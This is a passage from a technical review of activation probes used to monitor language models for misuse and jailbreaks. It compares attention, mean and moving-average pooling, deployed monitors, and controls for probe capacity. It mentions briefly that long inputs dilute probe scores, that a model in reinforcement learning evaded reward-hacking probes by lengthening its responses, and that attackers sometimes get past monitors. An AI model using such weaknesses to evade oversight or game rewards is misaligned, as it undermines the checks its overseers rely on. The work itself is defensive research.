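This success seems to conflict with the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, where the moving-average probe flagged 13.55% of long benign prompts and 75% of benign conversations about security. The two studies treat extreme token scores differently. Cunningham and colleagues apply the sigmoid before averaging, so one token can raise the average by at most 0.5. Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores, so one token with a score of 40 can raise the average by 20. The prompts in the Gemini study may also have been much longer. Neither study tested which difference matters.

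Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, improved the training of these probes. The new probe computes a linear score for every token from the activations of all layers. During training, it replaces each score with the mean of the last 16, which we can write as z_t. The loss then gives most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k/τ)

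loss = Σ_t w_t × (cross-entropy at position t)

The temperature τ is 1, so if a text has three positions with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 2, the third gets a weight of 0.995. If the text is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.15, compared with 2.72 for equal weights, so the probe is barely penalised for treating the first two positions as harmless. This is useful because a harmful conversation often begins harmlessly, and the label covers the whole conversation. If the text is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.12, compared with 0.72 for equal weights. The weighting therefore also penalises isolated false alarms, the main weakness of taking a maximum, more heavily.

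The formula for w_t resembles the softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues, but it is used only to weight errors during training, not to score new texts. To score a text, the probe computes a moving average of the token scores, which requires storing only one number. Dilution can still affect the training loss, because a position whose smoothed score is 6 higher than the rest holds half the weight among about 400 positions, and less in a longer text. This affects only what the probe learns, and extra tokens can't dilute its score once it is trained.

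Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Smoothing and loss weighting each reduced the share of successful attempts, and combining them worked best. Windows of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. With all layers included and the threshold set to allow false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary conversations, 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. They cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about prompts 50 times as long. They also didn't compare their probe with one that has a learned query.

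### Use in deployed systems

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their complete system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. The linear probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system flagged 0.05% of queries.

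Anthropic reports about 1% extra computation, down from 23.7% for its first system of this kind. The published figures don't separate long conversations from short ones. At Google, Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they don't say which design those probes use. Determined attackers can still sometimes get past each of these monitors.

Length can also change while a monitor is in use. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used probes during a language model's training to detect reward hacking, where the model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. In early experiments, mean and last-token probes were very sensitive to response length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer. The researchers therefore switched to a version of the MultiMax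 attention probe, but they give no error rates for the probes they abandoned.

A related problem arises when a monitor updates its score after every token. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probe predictions through long reasoning by language models and found that a running mean responds less and less to new tokens. A cumulative maximum, which keeps the largest value so far of each activation entry, gave a stable signal, and a learned classifier using it could still raise or lower its prediction.

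The running form of the attention probe should have the same problem as the mean. After 1,000 tokens with a logit of 0, a new token with a logit of 3 moves the score 2% of the way towards that token's own score, and after a million, only 0.002% of the way. A high score early in the input also falls as harmless text follows, so a monitor that acts only on the latest score could miss an attack that it had once detected.

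### Could the softmax adapt to length?

Language models' own attention heads have the same problem. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces failures to find the right document among a million tokens to the softmax, which spreads its weight more thinly as the collection grows. The paper studies two kinds of remedy. One gives the softmax information about the size of the collection. The other selects a shortlist of documents and applies attention only to those, much as rolling windows limit attention in a probe.

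A probe could use the first idea by multiplying every logit by ln n / ln 1,000, where n is the number of tokens in the input. A margin of 6.9, which gives a token half the weight among 1,000 tokens, would become 13.8 at a million tokens and still give it half the weight. The scaling would also enlarge the margins of stray tokens, so it might bring back the false alarms of the hard maximum. But it needs no training on long inputs, and the Gemini prompts would be a good test of it.

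Another option is to add a question after the input and probe the activation that follows it, so that the language model gathers the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that this suffix probe performed about as well as their moving-average probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that such a suffix consistently improved the detection of malicious prompts on benchmarks left out of training. Most of the improvement in ranking came from asking the model to classify at all, even by a meaningless criterion. Naming the real criterion helped mainly at low false positive rates.

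These tests used single chat messages, so the benefit for long inputs is still a conjecture. With a suffix, the probe doesn't need pooling, but the model's own attention must still pick up the harmful passage. *LongGuard*'s results suggest that this also becomes harder as the surrounding text grows.

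## How can the model's representations be told apart from the probe's own capacity?

An attention probe that flags a request for malware may be reading out the language model's own representation of the request as harmful. It may instead have learned to detect the word "malware", which a word-counting program could do without a language model. Two such probes can have the same AUROC on ordinary test data, but the one that relies on the word will fail when an attacker chooses other words. The same ambiguity arises when an attention probe outperforms a mean-pooled probe, because the query adds capacity as well as reducing the dilution caused by averaging over tokens.

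### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured a probe's own capacity with a task that has no linguistic content. Their real task was to label each word of a newspaper sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared, so "cat" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

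selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task could therefore easily come from its greater ability to memorise. Cutting the network to ten hidden units lowered control accuracy to 80.6% but barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

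The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to find in the first layer, and that the probe relies on it more there.

The obvious way to apply this method to whole texts is to give each text its own random label. No rule then connects the labels of the training texts to those of new texts, so every probe scores at chance on new texts, however much it can compute. Only a probe's fit to the training texts reveals its capacity. *Reasoning Theater* trained an attention probe on random labels, found chance accuracy, and concluded that the real probe was reading out information, not computing the answer. If each question had its own random label, that conclusion doesn't follow, because a probe able to compute the answer from the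 words would also have scored at chance.

A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task is to pick a few words at random and label a text positive if it contains any of them. A probe can learn this rule and apply it to new texts, even though the rule is arbitrary. The rule favors attention probes, which can concentrate their weight on a few tokens. If each word is instead randomly assigned a positive or negative vote and the majority decides the label, mean pooling has the advantage. A selectivity comparison between attention and mean pooling should therefore include both rules.

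A probe may also use a shortcut other than word identity, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the second control's by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they detected more than position. An attention probe with a position bias needs a similar control for text length.

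The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends selectivity as a baseline, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed a weakness in it. That paper uses the language model itself as the probe, with a learned prompt. Other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself, yet it reached 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't guarantee that the representations are irrelevant to the task. A label that depends only on the word is easy to predict from any activation that represents the word clearly, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

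### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading out a label and learning the task. Let X be the text, R the model's activations and Y the label. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, which is 1 for a balanced yes-or-no question. The mutual information is the amount by which knowing the activations reduces it:

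I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

The model computes its activations R from the text X, so R cannot contain more information about the label Y than X does. This is the data-processing inequality, I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X). Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two texts produce exactly the same activations. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the text from the activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does.

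The same holds for an untrained network that gives each text different activations. High accuracy therefore can't show what a model has worked out, if "worked out" means "added information". Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, since it gives the closest estimate of the mutual information.

This argument also applies to mean pooling. Above the embedding layer, two texts will almost never have exactly the same average activation, so a perfect probe could recover the whole text from the mean. By this measure, diluting a signal by averaging loses no information, so attention pooling can't improve on the mean.

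Pimentel and colleagues proposed measuring how much the activations add to a simpler representation c(R), such as a fixed vector for each word that ignores context:

gain = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R))

In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given a fixed word vector and to 0.23 bits given a BERT activation, a gain of 0.16 bits over the word vector. In Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because the activation R determines the word vector c(R), so the estimate must reflect how hard it was for the probe to learn from limited data. They recommended that future work study "ease of extraction" but did not define it.

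They also criticise control tasks because each word has one random label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table, and maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning the words of a language depends on it. That is a fair point about knowledge of language, but it is less persuasive for a misuse monitor, because an attacker can avoid the words on a memorised list.

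### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition of the missing kind. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader can use:

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | R) that any predictor f in V can achieve

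I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here f(Y | R) is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label, and H_V(Y) is the same lowest average for predictors that ignore the activations. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information. The data-processing inequality no longer applies if V contains only linear probes, because a model can then increase I_V by converting information about the label into a form that a linear probe can use.

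For probes, V-information is the reduction in cross-entropy compared with guessing without the activations. Suppose half the texts are positive, so guessing gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit per text. If the best mean-pooled probe has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits and the best attention probe 0.3, the V-information is 0.4 bits for mean-pooled probes and 0.7 for attention probes. Since the attention family contains every mean-pooled probe, its V-information can't be lower, even when a trained attention probe does worse on new texts.

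*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) answers the objection differently, by proving that processing can increase the information available to someone who is still learning from data how the inputs relate to the labels. So either limited computation or limited data is enough to make a model's processing useful.

Neither definition separates what the model worked out from what was already plain in the words. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, addressed this by giving the probe both representations. With B for the word embeddings and R for a later layer, they compare a probe on the two vectors joined together with a probe on B and a vector of zeros:

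I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Suppose an attention probe has a cross-entropy of 0.35 bits on the embeddings alone and 0.25 on the embeddings and layer 31 together. Layer 31 then adds 0.10 bits that this kind of probe could not get from the embeddings alone. Subtracting the score on the embeddings from the score on layer 31 alone can understate this contribution, because a later layer may represent new information while making some word identities harder to read. Hewitt and colleagues found this effect in ELMo, where the second layer's deficit in part-of-speech information shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02 once the probe also had the embeddings.

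### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but the receiver needs the probe too.

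The variational code counts the cost of the probe directly. Let α be a distribution over the probe's weights that both sides agree on beforehand, and β the distribution after training:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of [log₂ p(y_1 | r_1) + … + log₂ p(y_N | r_N)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the weights, and the rest is the number needed to encode the labels given the probe.

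The online code avoids sending any weights. The sender transmits the first t_1 labels without a probe, which costs log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, and retrain on everything so far:

L_online = t_1 log₂ K − [log₂ p_1(block 2) + log₂ p_2(block 3) + …]

Here p_i is the probe after training on the first i blocks. Suppose 800 texts with yes-or-no labels are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. A probe whose cross-entropy on the last three blocks is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label needs 100 + 50 + 60 + 80 = 290 bits. A probe that learns more slowly, with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, needs 410 bits, although both finish at 0.2. The second pattern is plausible for an attention probe with few examples, since McKenzie and colleagues found that it overtakes the mean only on larger training sets.

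Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Of the ten probe sizes and depths they tested, eight gave higher accuracy on the random labels, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real ones. They also tested probes that pooled the words of a phrase with learned attention, and for these the online code was always longer on a randomised ELMo than on the trained one.

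Description length therefore detects memorisation well, but it can't detect a keyword rule by itself. A probe can learn a simple rule such as "positive if the text contains *malware*" from few examples, so the rule's code is short. Comparing the code length on the embeddings with the code length on a later layer is useful here.

### Three sources of an attention probe's gain

The older debate was mostly about probes that label one word at a time, so the probe never had to decide where to look. An attention probe does, and its lead over the mean can come from three sources:

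- **Access.** The model has computed the evidence, and a linear probe could read it at some tokens, but averaging dilutes it.
- **Search.** The query and value vectors pick out tokens by surface features such as word identity, so the probe classifies the text itself.
- **Overfitting.** The extra weights fit coincidences in the training texts. This can't improve the expected score on new texts, but it can create an apparent gain if researchers compare training scores or pick the best of many probes on the test set.

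Access and search can also occur together. For example, a query might select commas by their identity while the value vector extracts what the model has encoded there about the whole sentence. The probe then selects positions by a surface feature, but the evidence still comes from the model. The probe becomes a text classifier only if the token scores also depend on surface features.

An attention probe can find a keyword using only fixed word embeddings, without any contextual processing by the model. Suppose the embeddings have two entries: (1, 0) for "write", (−1, 0) for "some", (2, 0) for "poems" and (0, 1) for "malware". The probe has q = (0, 7), v = (0, 2) and b = −1, so "malware" has a logit of 7 and a token score of 2, and every other word has 0 for both. In "write some malware", the keyword gets 0.998 of the weight and the final score f + b is about 1. In "write some poems", the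 final score is −1. A single "malware" keeps the final score positive in any text of up to 1,097 tokens.

If the other words all scored exactly zero, a mean-pooled probe could learn the same rule by using a longer value vector. Real vocabularies have many more words than an embedding has entries, so the other words can't all do so. Suppose the second entry of their embeddings varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each text has 1,000 tokens. One keyword then raises the mean score by 0.002, while the mean varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.006, so the mean-pooled probe has an AUROC of only 0.59. The attention probe gives f of about 1.00 with the keyword and 0.14 without it, with variation of about 0.01, so its AUROC is practically 1. Learned weighting therefore raises the AUROC by 0.41 without any contribution from the layers above the embeddings.

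The same rule can work on a later layer, because the residual stream is a running sum that starts with the embedding. A probe's success at layer 31 therefore doesn't show that the 31 layers contributed. This is a practical concern, because *False Sense of Security* (2025) concludes that probes for malicious prompts mainly learn trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions.

Using a small probe does not prevent it from learning the task by itself either. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) derives that if a probe's weights hold P bits and its N training labels follow no pattern, its training accuracy can exceed one half only by an amount on the order of √(P/N). This limit does not apply when the labels follow a keyword rule, because the rule is a pattern. Specifying one token out of 100,000 takes 17 bits, so a probe much too small to memorise its training set can still learn the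 rule.

### Controls for overfitting and extra capacity

Testing a probe on new texts is the first safeguard against overfitting. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 neural-network probes, and 591 of them ranked the right answer in their top ten on at least 95% of training examples. Of those 591, 426 did so on less than 10% of test examples. The test scores are enough to reveal such failures, although the paper credits control tasks with catching them.

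Training a probe on random labels for each text measures how much it can memorise. If an attention probe fits random labels much better than a mean-pooled probe does, its better fit to the real labels on the training texts means little. If both probes fit the random labels perfectly, which is likely when the activations have more dimensions than there are texts, this control can't be used to compare them.

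A second control is a mean-pooled probe with as many weights as the attention probe. It must use the extra weights non-linearly, for example in a two-unit neural network on the average activation x̄, because adding a second linear vector still gives a single linear probe: v_1·x̄ + v_2·x̄ = (v_1 + v_2)·x̄. If this control performs as well as the attention probe, the attention probe's gain comes from extra flexibility and not from weighting the tokens. If it performs worse, token weighting matters, but the attention probe could still be relying on a keyword. The two probes may also differ in capacity despite having the same number of weights, since they can compute different functions.

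*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, trains probes with a range of hidden widths rather than a single matched size. It trains them on both real and shuffled labels and tests whether extra width helps more on the real ones. The same sweep would work for the number of heads in an attention probe.

Freezing the query while still training v tests whether the query has to be learned. A query frozen at zero weights all tokens equally, so the probe takes their mean. A frozen random query gives uneven weights unrelated to the task. If it does as well as the learned query, uneven weighting alone is enough. The random query needs the same norm as the learned one, because a very small norm gives almost a mean and a very large norm puts nearly all the weight on one arbitrary token.

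A more informative test would reuse the query from a probe trained on an unrelated task. If most of the gain remains, the query probably attends to positions that are useful for many tasks, such as punctuation. If the gain disappears, the useful positions are specific to the task, but the original query may select them based on either the words themselves or the model's processing of them.

### Controls that separate access from search

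The table gives the result to expect from each control if the gain came entirely from access or entirely from search. "Gain" means the attention probe's lead over the ordinary mean-pooled probe on new texts.

| Control | Access | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen query | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Attention probe on the embedding layer | Score falls | Score holds |
| Attention probe on a randomly initialised model | Score falls | Score holds |
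| Value vector trained at known positions, later layer | Matches the attention probe | Matches the attention probe |
| Value vector trained at known positions, embedding layer | Score falls | Matches the attention probe |

The most direct way to test whether keywords explain a probe's score is to train the same probe on the embedding layer. A similar score there shows that keywords are enough to do equally well on the dataset, although the probe on the later layer may still use something else. A much lower score shows that the later layer helps, but perhaps only by combining neighbouring words, as in "not harmful". The control cannot rule this out because an attention probe on embeddings ignores word order unless it has a position bias.

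Classifiers that use only the text can narrow this gap. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains four of them on the same examples as its probe, using single words, words plus adjacent pairs, short sequences of characters, and text length. McKenzie and colleagues compared their attention probe with a word-count classifier, and the probe clearly did better on unfamiliar data. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the probe beat such a classifier only slightly before the model had reasoned, but by much more afterwards. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that beating such a baseline shows an advantage over that particular way of using the text, but doesn't show that the text lacked the information.

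A randomly initialised model keeps the architecture, including the mixing of information between tokens, but lacks anything learned in training. It is more useful to keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers above, because a fall in the score then can't come from worse embeddings. Probes can score well even on untrained networks. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.928 on one task before the model had any training. If an attention probe scores as well on random layers as on trained ones, the trained layers have added nothing that the probe needs. A lower score on random layers is harder to interpret, because they may also scramble word identities that the trained model preserves.

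One random network may be unusual, so the control needs several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the comparison as a significance test. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 networks. Randomly rotating the activations, which the paper also suggests, changes almost nothing for an attention probe. If M is a rotation, (Mq)·(Mx) = q·x, so a probe with q and v rotated the same way gives exactly the same scores.

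A randomised network still receives the words in the text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), a study of sparse autoencoders, adds a control that replaces the token embeddings with random vectors. Randomised models scored much closer to the trained model than to this control, which suggests that much of the score came from the words. If every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, an attention probe can use little except text length and position, so any score above chance suggests that it used those.

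The last two rows of the table require texts in which the position of the evidence is known, such as Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, where it is at the end of the reply. A researcher can train an ordinary linear probe on the activations at that position, using the same position in positive and negative examples. If this probe does well on the later layer and poorly on the embeddings, the model represents the evidence linearly at that position. If it also matches the attention probe, and a probe on the mean activation does worse, dilution is enough to explain the attention probe's gain. The control misses evidence that the model has moved elsewhere, so a poor score at the expected word may only mean that the model stored the evidence at another token, such as the next comma.

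None of these controls examines the query and the value vector separately. A split probe could do that by computing the logits from the embeddings and the token scores from a later layer:

u_j = q·e_j and s_j = v·x_j, where e_j is the embedding of token j

If the split probe performs as well as the full one, word identity is enough to find the right positions. Computing the token scores from the embeddings as well then tests whether word identity is also enough to score the tokens at those positions. A large drop in performance at this second step would mean the probe finds tokens by word identity but uses the model's representations to score them.

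These comparisons all assume that training works equally well in every condition. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, for example, class imbalance hampered the training of the attention probes, and correcting it only partly closed their gap to the mean. A similar training failure on the embedding layer would make the later layers look essential. Each control therefore needs its own tuning, with as many random starts as the main probe.

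## What do the experiments show about where the gains come from?

Experiments on text and images make it unlikely that attention probes do better simply because they have more weights. Overfitting is also a poor explanation, since in one study the gain was larger on unfamiliar data. For image models, the gain depends strongly on the model's training objective, which is good evidence for access. For language models, access and search are still hard to separate. The closest available control suggests that the words alone account for a large part of a probe's accuracy.

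### Does the number of weights explain the gain?

The softmax probe scored slightly higher than the attention probe on the test data of McKenzie and colleagues, although it has half as many weights, the same number as a mean-pooled probe. Any gain the attention probe made over mean pooling therefore did not require a second vector.

This is evidence that the number of weights doesn't explain the gains, but it doesn't rule out capacity in general. Softmax weighting is non-linear, so a softmax probe can compute functions that a mean-pooled probe with the same number of weights can't. In the earlier "malware" example, a softmax probe with v = (0, 35) and a temperature of 5 gives the keyword a logit of 7 and every other word a logit of 0. These logits produce the same attention weights as in the two-vector probe, so a softmax probe can detect a keyword just as well. All three probes also had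 similar scores, so there is only a small gain to explain.

Experiments on vision models show larger gains and use better controls. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes one vector per patch, much as a language model computes one per token. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of pooling these vectors. The table shows results for one medium-sized masked autoencoder (MAE), a model that learns by reconstructing hidden patches, on sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

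| Probe | Trained weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.77 million | 66.7% |
| Mean, then an extra linear layer | 1.36 million | 68.0% |
| One query | 0.77 million | 71.7% |
| One set of attention weights, computed by a three-layer network | 1.95 million | 72.8% |
| 12 queries and a value matrix | 1.36 million | 75.1% |
| 48 queries and a smaller value matrix | 0.2 million | 70.3% |

Nearly all the weights in the first and third rows belong to the classifier for the 1,000 classes. The single query adds 769 weights to the mean-pooled probe and raises accuracy by 5 points, while the extra linear layer adds about 590,000 weights and raises accuracy by 1.3 points. Two linear layers in a row can compute only what one can, so the gain from the extra layer must come from easier training.

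The probes in the second and fifth rows are the closest in size, with about 1.36 million weights each. They differ by 12 queries, or roughly 9,000 weights, and by 7.1 points of accuracy. The probe in the last row has about a quarter as many weights as the mean-pooled probe but is 3.6 points more accurate.

A version with 64 queries reached 75.6%, outperforming a full transformer block that needed more than ten times as much computation. But on a dataset of bird species, a much heavier probe outperformed a lighter one, 77.8% to 75.9%.

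The learned queries also worked with less training data. The probe closed 75% of the gap between linear probing and retraining the whole model when trained on 5% of the ImageNet training images (about 64,000), and 50% when trained on all of them. Most probes for language models have far fewer than 64,000 examples, so this doesn't conflict with the mean's advantage on small sets of text.

### Larger probes on language models

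Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, compared three sizes of probe for detecting toxic or harmful prompts. Each probe first pools the tokens within every layer, then pools the resulting layer summaries and applies a linear classifier. Direct pooling uses a fixed mean or maximum at both stages. The scoring gate instead learns a weight vector w for each stage and layer, and computes the logit of each token or layer summary as

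u_i = tanh(w·x_i)

A softmax then turns the logits into weights. The third probe uses multi-head self-attention, in which each token has its own query and can attend to every other token before pooling. It is closer to an extra layer of the language model than to an attention probe with one learned query.

The table gives F1 scores in percent. ToxicChat contains prompts from real users, and WildGuardMix combines several sources of harmful and harmless prompts.

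| Language model and test | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights added to Llama-3.2-3B | 3,000 | 100,000 | 35 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ToxicChat | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ToxicChat | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ToxicChat | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WildGuardMix | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |

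Every increase in size improved the score, so these results, unlike the vision results, don't rule out capacity as the source of the gains. The last row is evidence against overfitting, because a probe that had merely fitted coincidences in its training texts should lose its lead on a different dataset. The gate's lead over direct pooling instead grew from 7.0 points when both probes trained on ToxicChat to 11.5 points when they trained on WildGuardMix and had to transfer. Its lead in area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also grew, from 0.04 to 0.14. The self-attention probe transferred best, even though it has over 3,000 weights for every prompt in ToxicChat.

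The gate learns weights for layers as well as tokens, so some or all of its gain may come from favouring the most useful layers rather than from weighting tokens.

The formula limits how sharply the gate can concentrate on a keyword, so the gate can reduce the influence of uninformative tokens but not eliminate it. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no token can have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In a 100-token text, one token can get at most about 7% of the total weight.

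The self-attention probe has no such limit and can combine words itself, for instance to tell "harmful" from "not harmful". Its lead over the gate may therefore come from new features that the probe computes. All three probes also receive the embedding layer, so they can use word identity without relying on the later layers. We can't tell from F1 scores alone how much they did so.

### What can the Gemini results separate?

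In the Gemini study, the attention probe had a much lower overall test error than the linear mean-pooled probe. But Kramár and colleagues put a two-layer MLP before the attention and none before the linear probe. The MLP gives the attention probe more than 100 times as many weights and makes its scoring of each token non-linear. Comparing it with a mean-pooled MLP probe would separate the effect of the MLP from that of the attention weighting. Kramár and colleagues define such a probe and mention it as a baseline, but they leave it out of their main results table.

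Additional tests by Kramár and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B suggest that both the MLP and the training method matter. Over nine datasets in ethics, news and other subjects, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.815 for a linear probe trained with the same code and 0.951 for logistic regression from an earlier study. They attribute the linear probe's low score to a set-up tuned for much larger probes. The attention probe's apparent gain falls from 0.17 to 0.03 when the baseline is the logistic regression instead of that linear probe.

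On one of these datasets, about whether everyday actions are morally acceptable, the attention probe scored 0.94. The corresponding score in the earlier study was 0.86. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the MLP's additional capacity explains the difference. If so, the MLP improved this score by more than the attention probe's typical lead over logistic regression.

The main results include a cleaner comparison. Researchers applied known jailbreaks to short attack prompts, such as appending a suffix designed to get past a model's safeguards. The table compares three probes on these prompts and on ordinary short benign ones.

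| Probe | MLP | Learned query | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms on short benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | No | No | 70.5% | 1.05% |
| Linear, moving average | No | No | 3.0% | 1.01% |
| Attention | Yes | Yes | 2.4% | 0.3% |

Both linear probes learn v with a plain mean and differ only in how they combine a new text's token scores. Changing how the scores are combined removed nearly all the misses without raising false alarms on ordinary short prompts, although the moving-average probe did much worse on other benign sets. So the mean seems to fail on jailbreaks mostly because it dilutes the high token scores, and fixing this required neither an MLP nor a query. This result fits both access and search, because the high scores could come from the model's representation of an attack or from words typical of attacks.

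The results of training on long inputs also only partly explain where the gains come from. After this training, the attention probe missed almost no long attacks, and Kramár and colleagues rightly conclude that attention probes have enough capacity for long inputs. The probe trained on short inputs therefore failed because it hadn't learned the right weights from those examples.

Success after training on long inputs doesn't show that the probe relies on the model's understanding of an attack. Each long attack contains a short harmful request, which a probe might find from cyberattack vocabulary alone. The study has no mean-pooled probe trained on long inputs, so it can't show how much of the improvement depends on learned weighting. Training on long inputs also used small batches, whereas the other probes used full-batch training.

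### Why does the pretraining objective matter?

Psomas and colleagues found that an attention probe's gain over a linear probe differs greatly between models tested on the same images, which suggests that the gain doesn't come mostly from the probe itself. In most rows of the table below, the linear probe uses the [CLS] vector, which comes from an extra position in many vision transformers and can serve as a summary of the image. For DiT and AIMv2, it uses the mean of the patch vectors. The attention probe has 32 queries and always pools the patch vectors.

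| Model and size | Training objective | Linear | Attention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, small | Reconstruct hidden patches | 47.4% | 64.6% | +17.2 |
| MAE, medium | Reconstruct hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% | +7.9 |
| MAE, large | Reconstruct hidden patches | 76.0% | 79.3% | +3.3 |
| SimMIM, medium | Reconstruct hidden patches | 51.5% | 65.1% | +13.6 |
| DINO, medium | Match summaries of different views of an image | 77.3% | 77.8% | +0.5 |
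| DiT, extra large | Remove noise from images | 32.7% | 57.0% | +24.3 |
| AIMv2, large | Generate images and text in sequence | 84.8% | 85.9% | +1.1 |

DINO is trained directly to produce a good summary of the whole image, so its [CLS] vector already holds most of what a classifier needs. MAE is trained to encode accurate information about individual patches, which does not require a good summary vector. The attention probe gains much more on MAE because it can collect information spread over the patches. The model size, probe, images and labels were the same in both cases, so the difference in gain must depend on how each model represents the images.

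In a conference presentation, Psomas and colleagues compared the large MAE with the medium DINO, which differ in size but have similar linear scores. The similar scores matter because a low linear score leaves more room for improvement, and the gains in the table tend to be largest where the linear score is lowest. Despite this similarity, the large MAE gained 3.3 points and DINO only 0.5. The medium MAE also gained more than the medium DINO, at 7.9 points, but their linear scores are further apart.

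The training objective doesn't fully explain the gains. AIMv2 learns to generate its inputs, yet it gained only 1.1 points. BEiTv2 and SimMIM both learn by predicting hidden patches, but BEiTv2 gained 2.7 points, far less than SimMIM at the same size.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, also found a large gain for MAE. After a short training run on ImageNet, attention pooling reached 67.7% and the mean 58.1%. But for DINOv2, a successor to DINO, probes that used only the patches did worse than a linear probe on the [CLS] vector on a dataset of bird species. The [CLS] probe reached 89.5%, while the mean of the patches reached 68.6%. Even a transformer probe with about 3 million weights reached only 87.3% from the patches, so its flexibility didn't fully make up for leaving out the position where the model had collected the evidence.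 On a dataset of car models, the same transformer probe beat the [CLS] vector by 89.8% to 87.5%.

These results are the strongest support for access, but they may not carry over to text. A decoder language model has to predict the next token at every position, so its training encourages every token, including the last, to collect useful information from the preceding text. None of its tokens is like MAE's [CLS] vector, which needn't summarise anything, or DINO's, whose main purpose is to summarise. In *ReLope*, the gain from attention pooling almost vanished when captions replaced the photographs, which also suggests that images and text differ.

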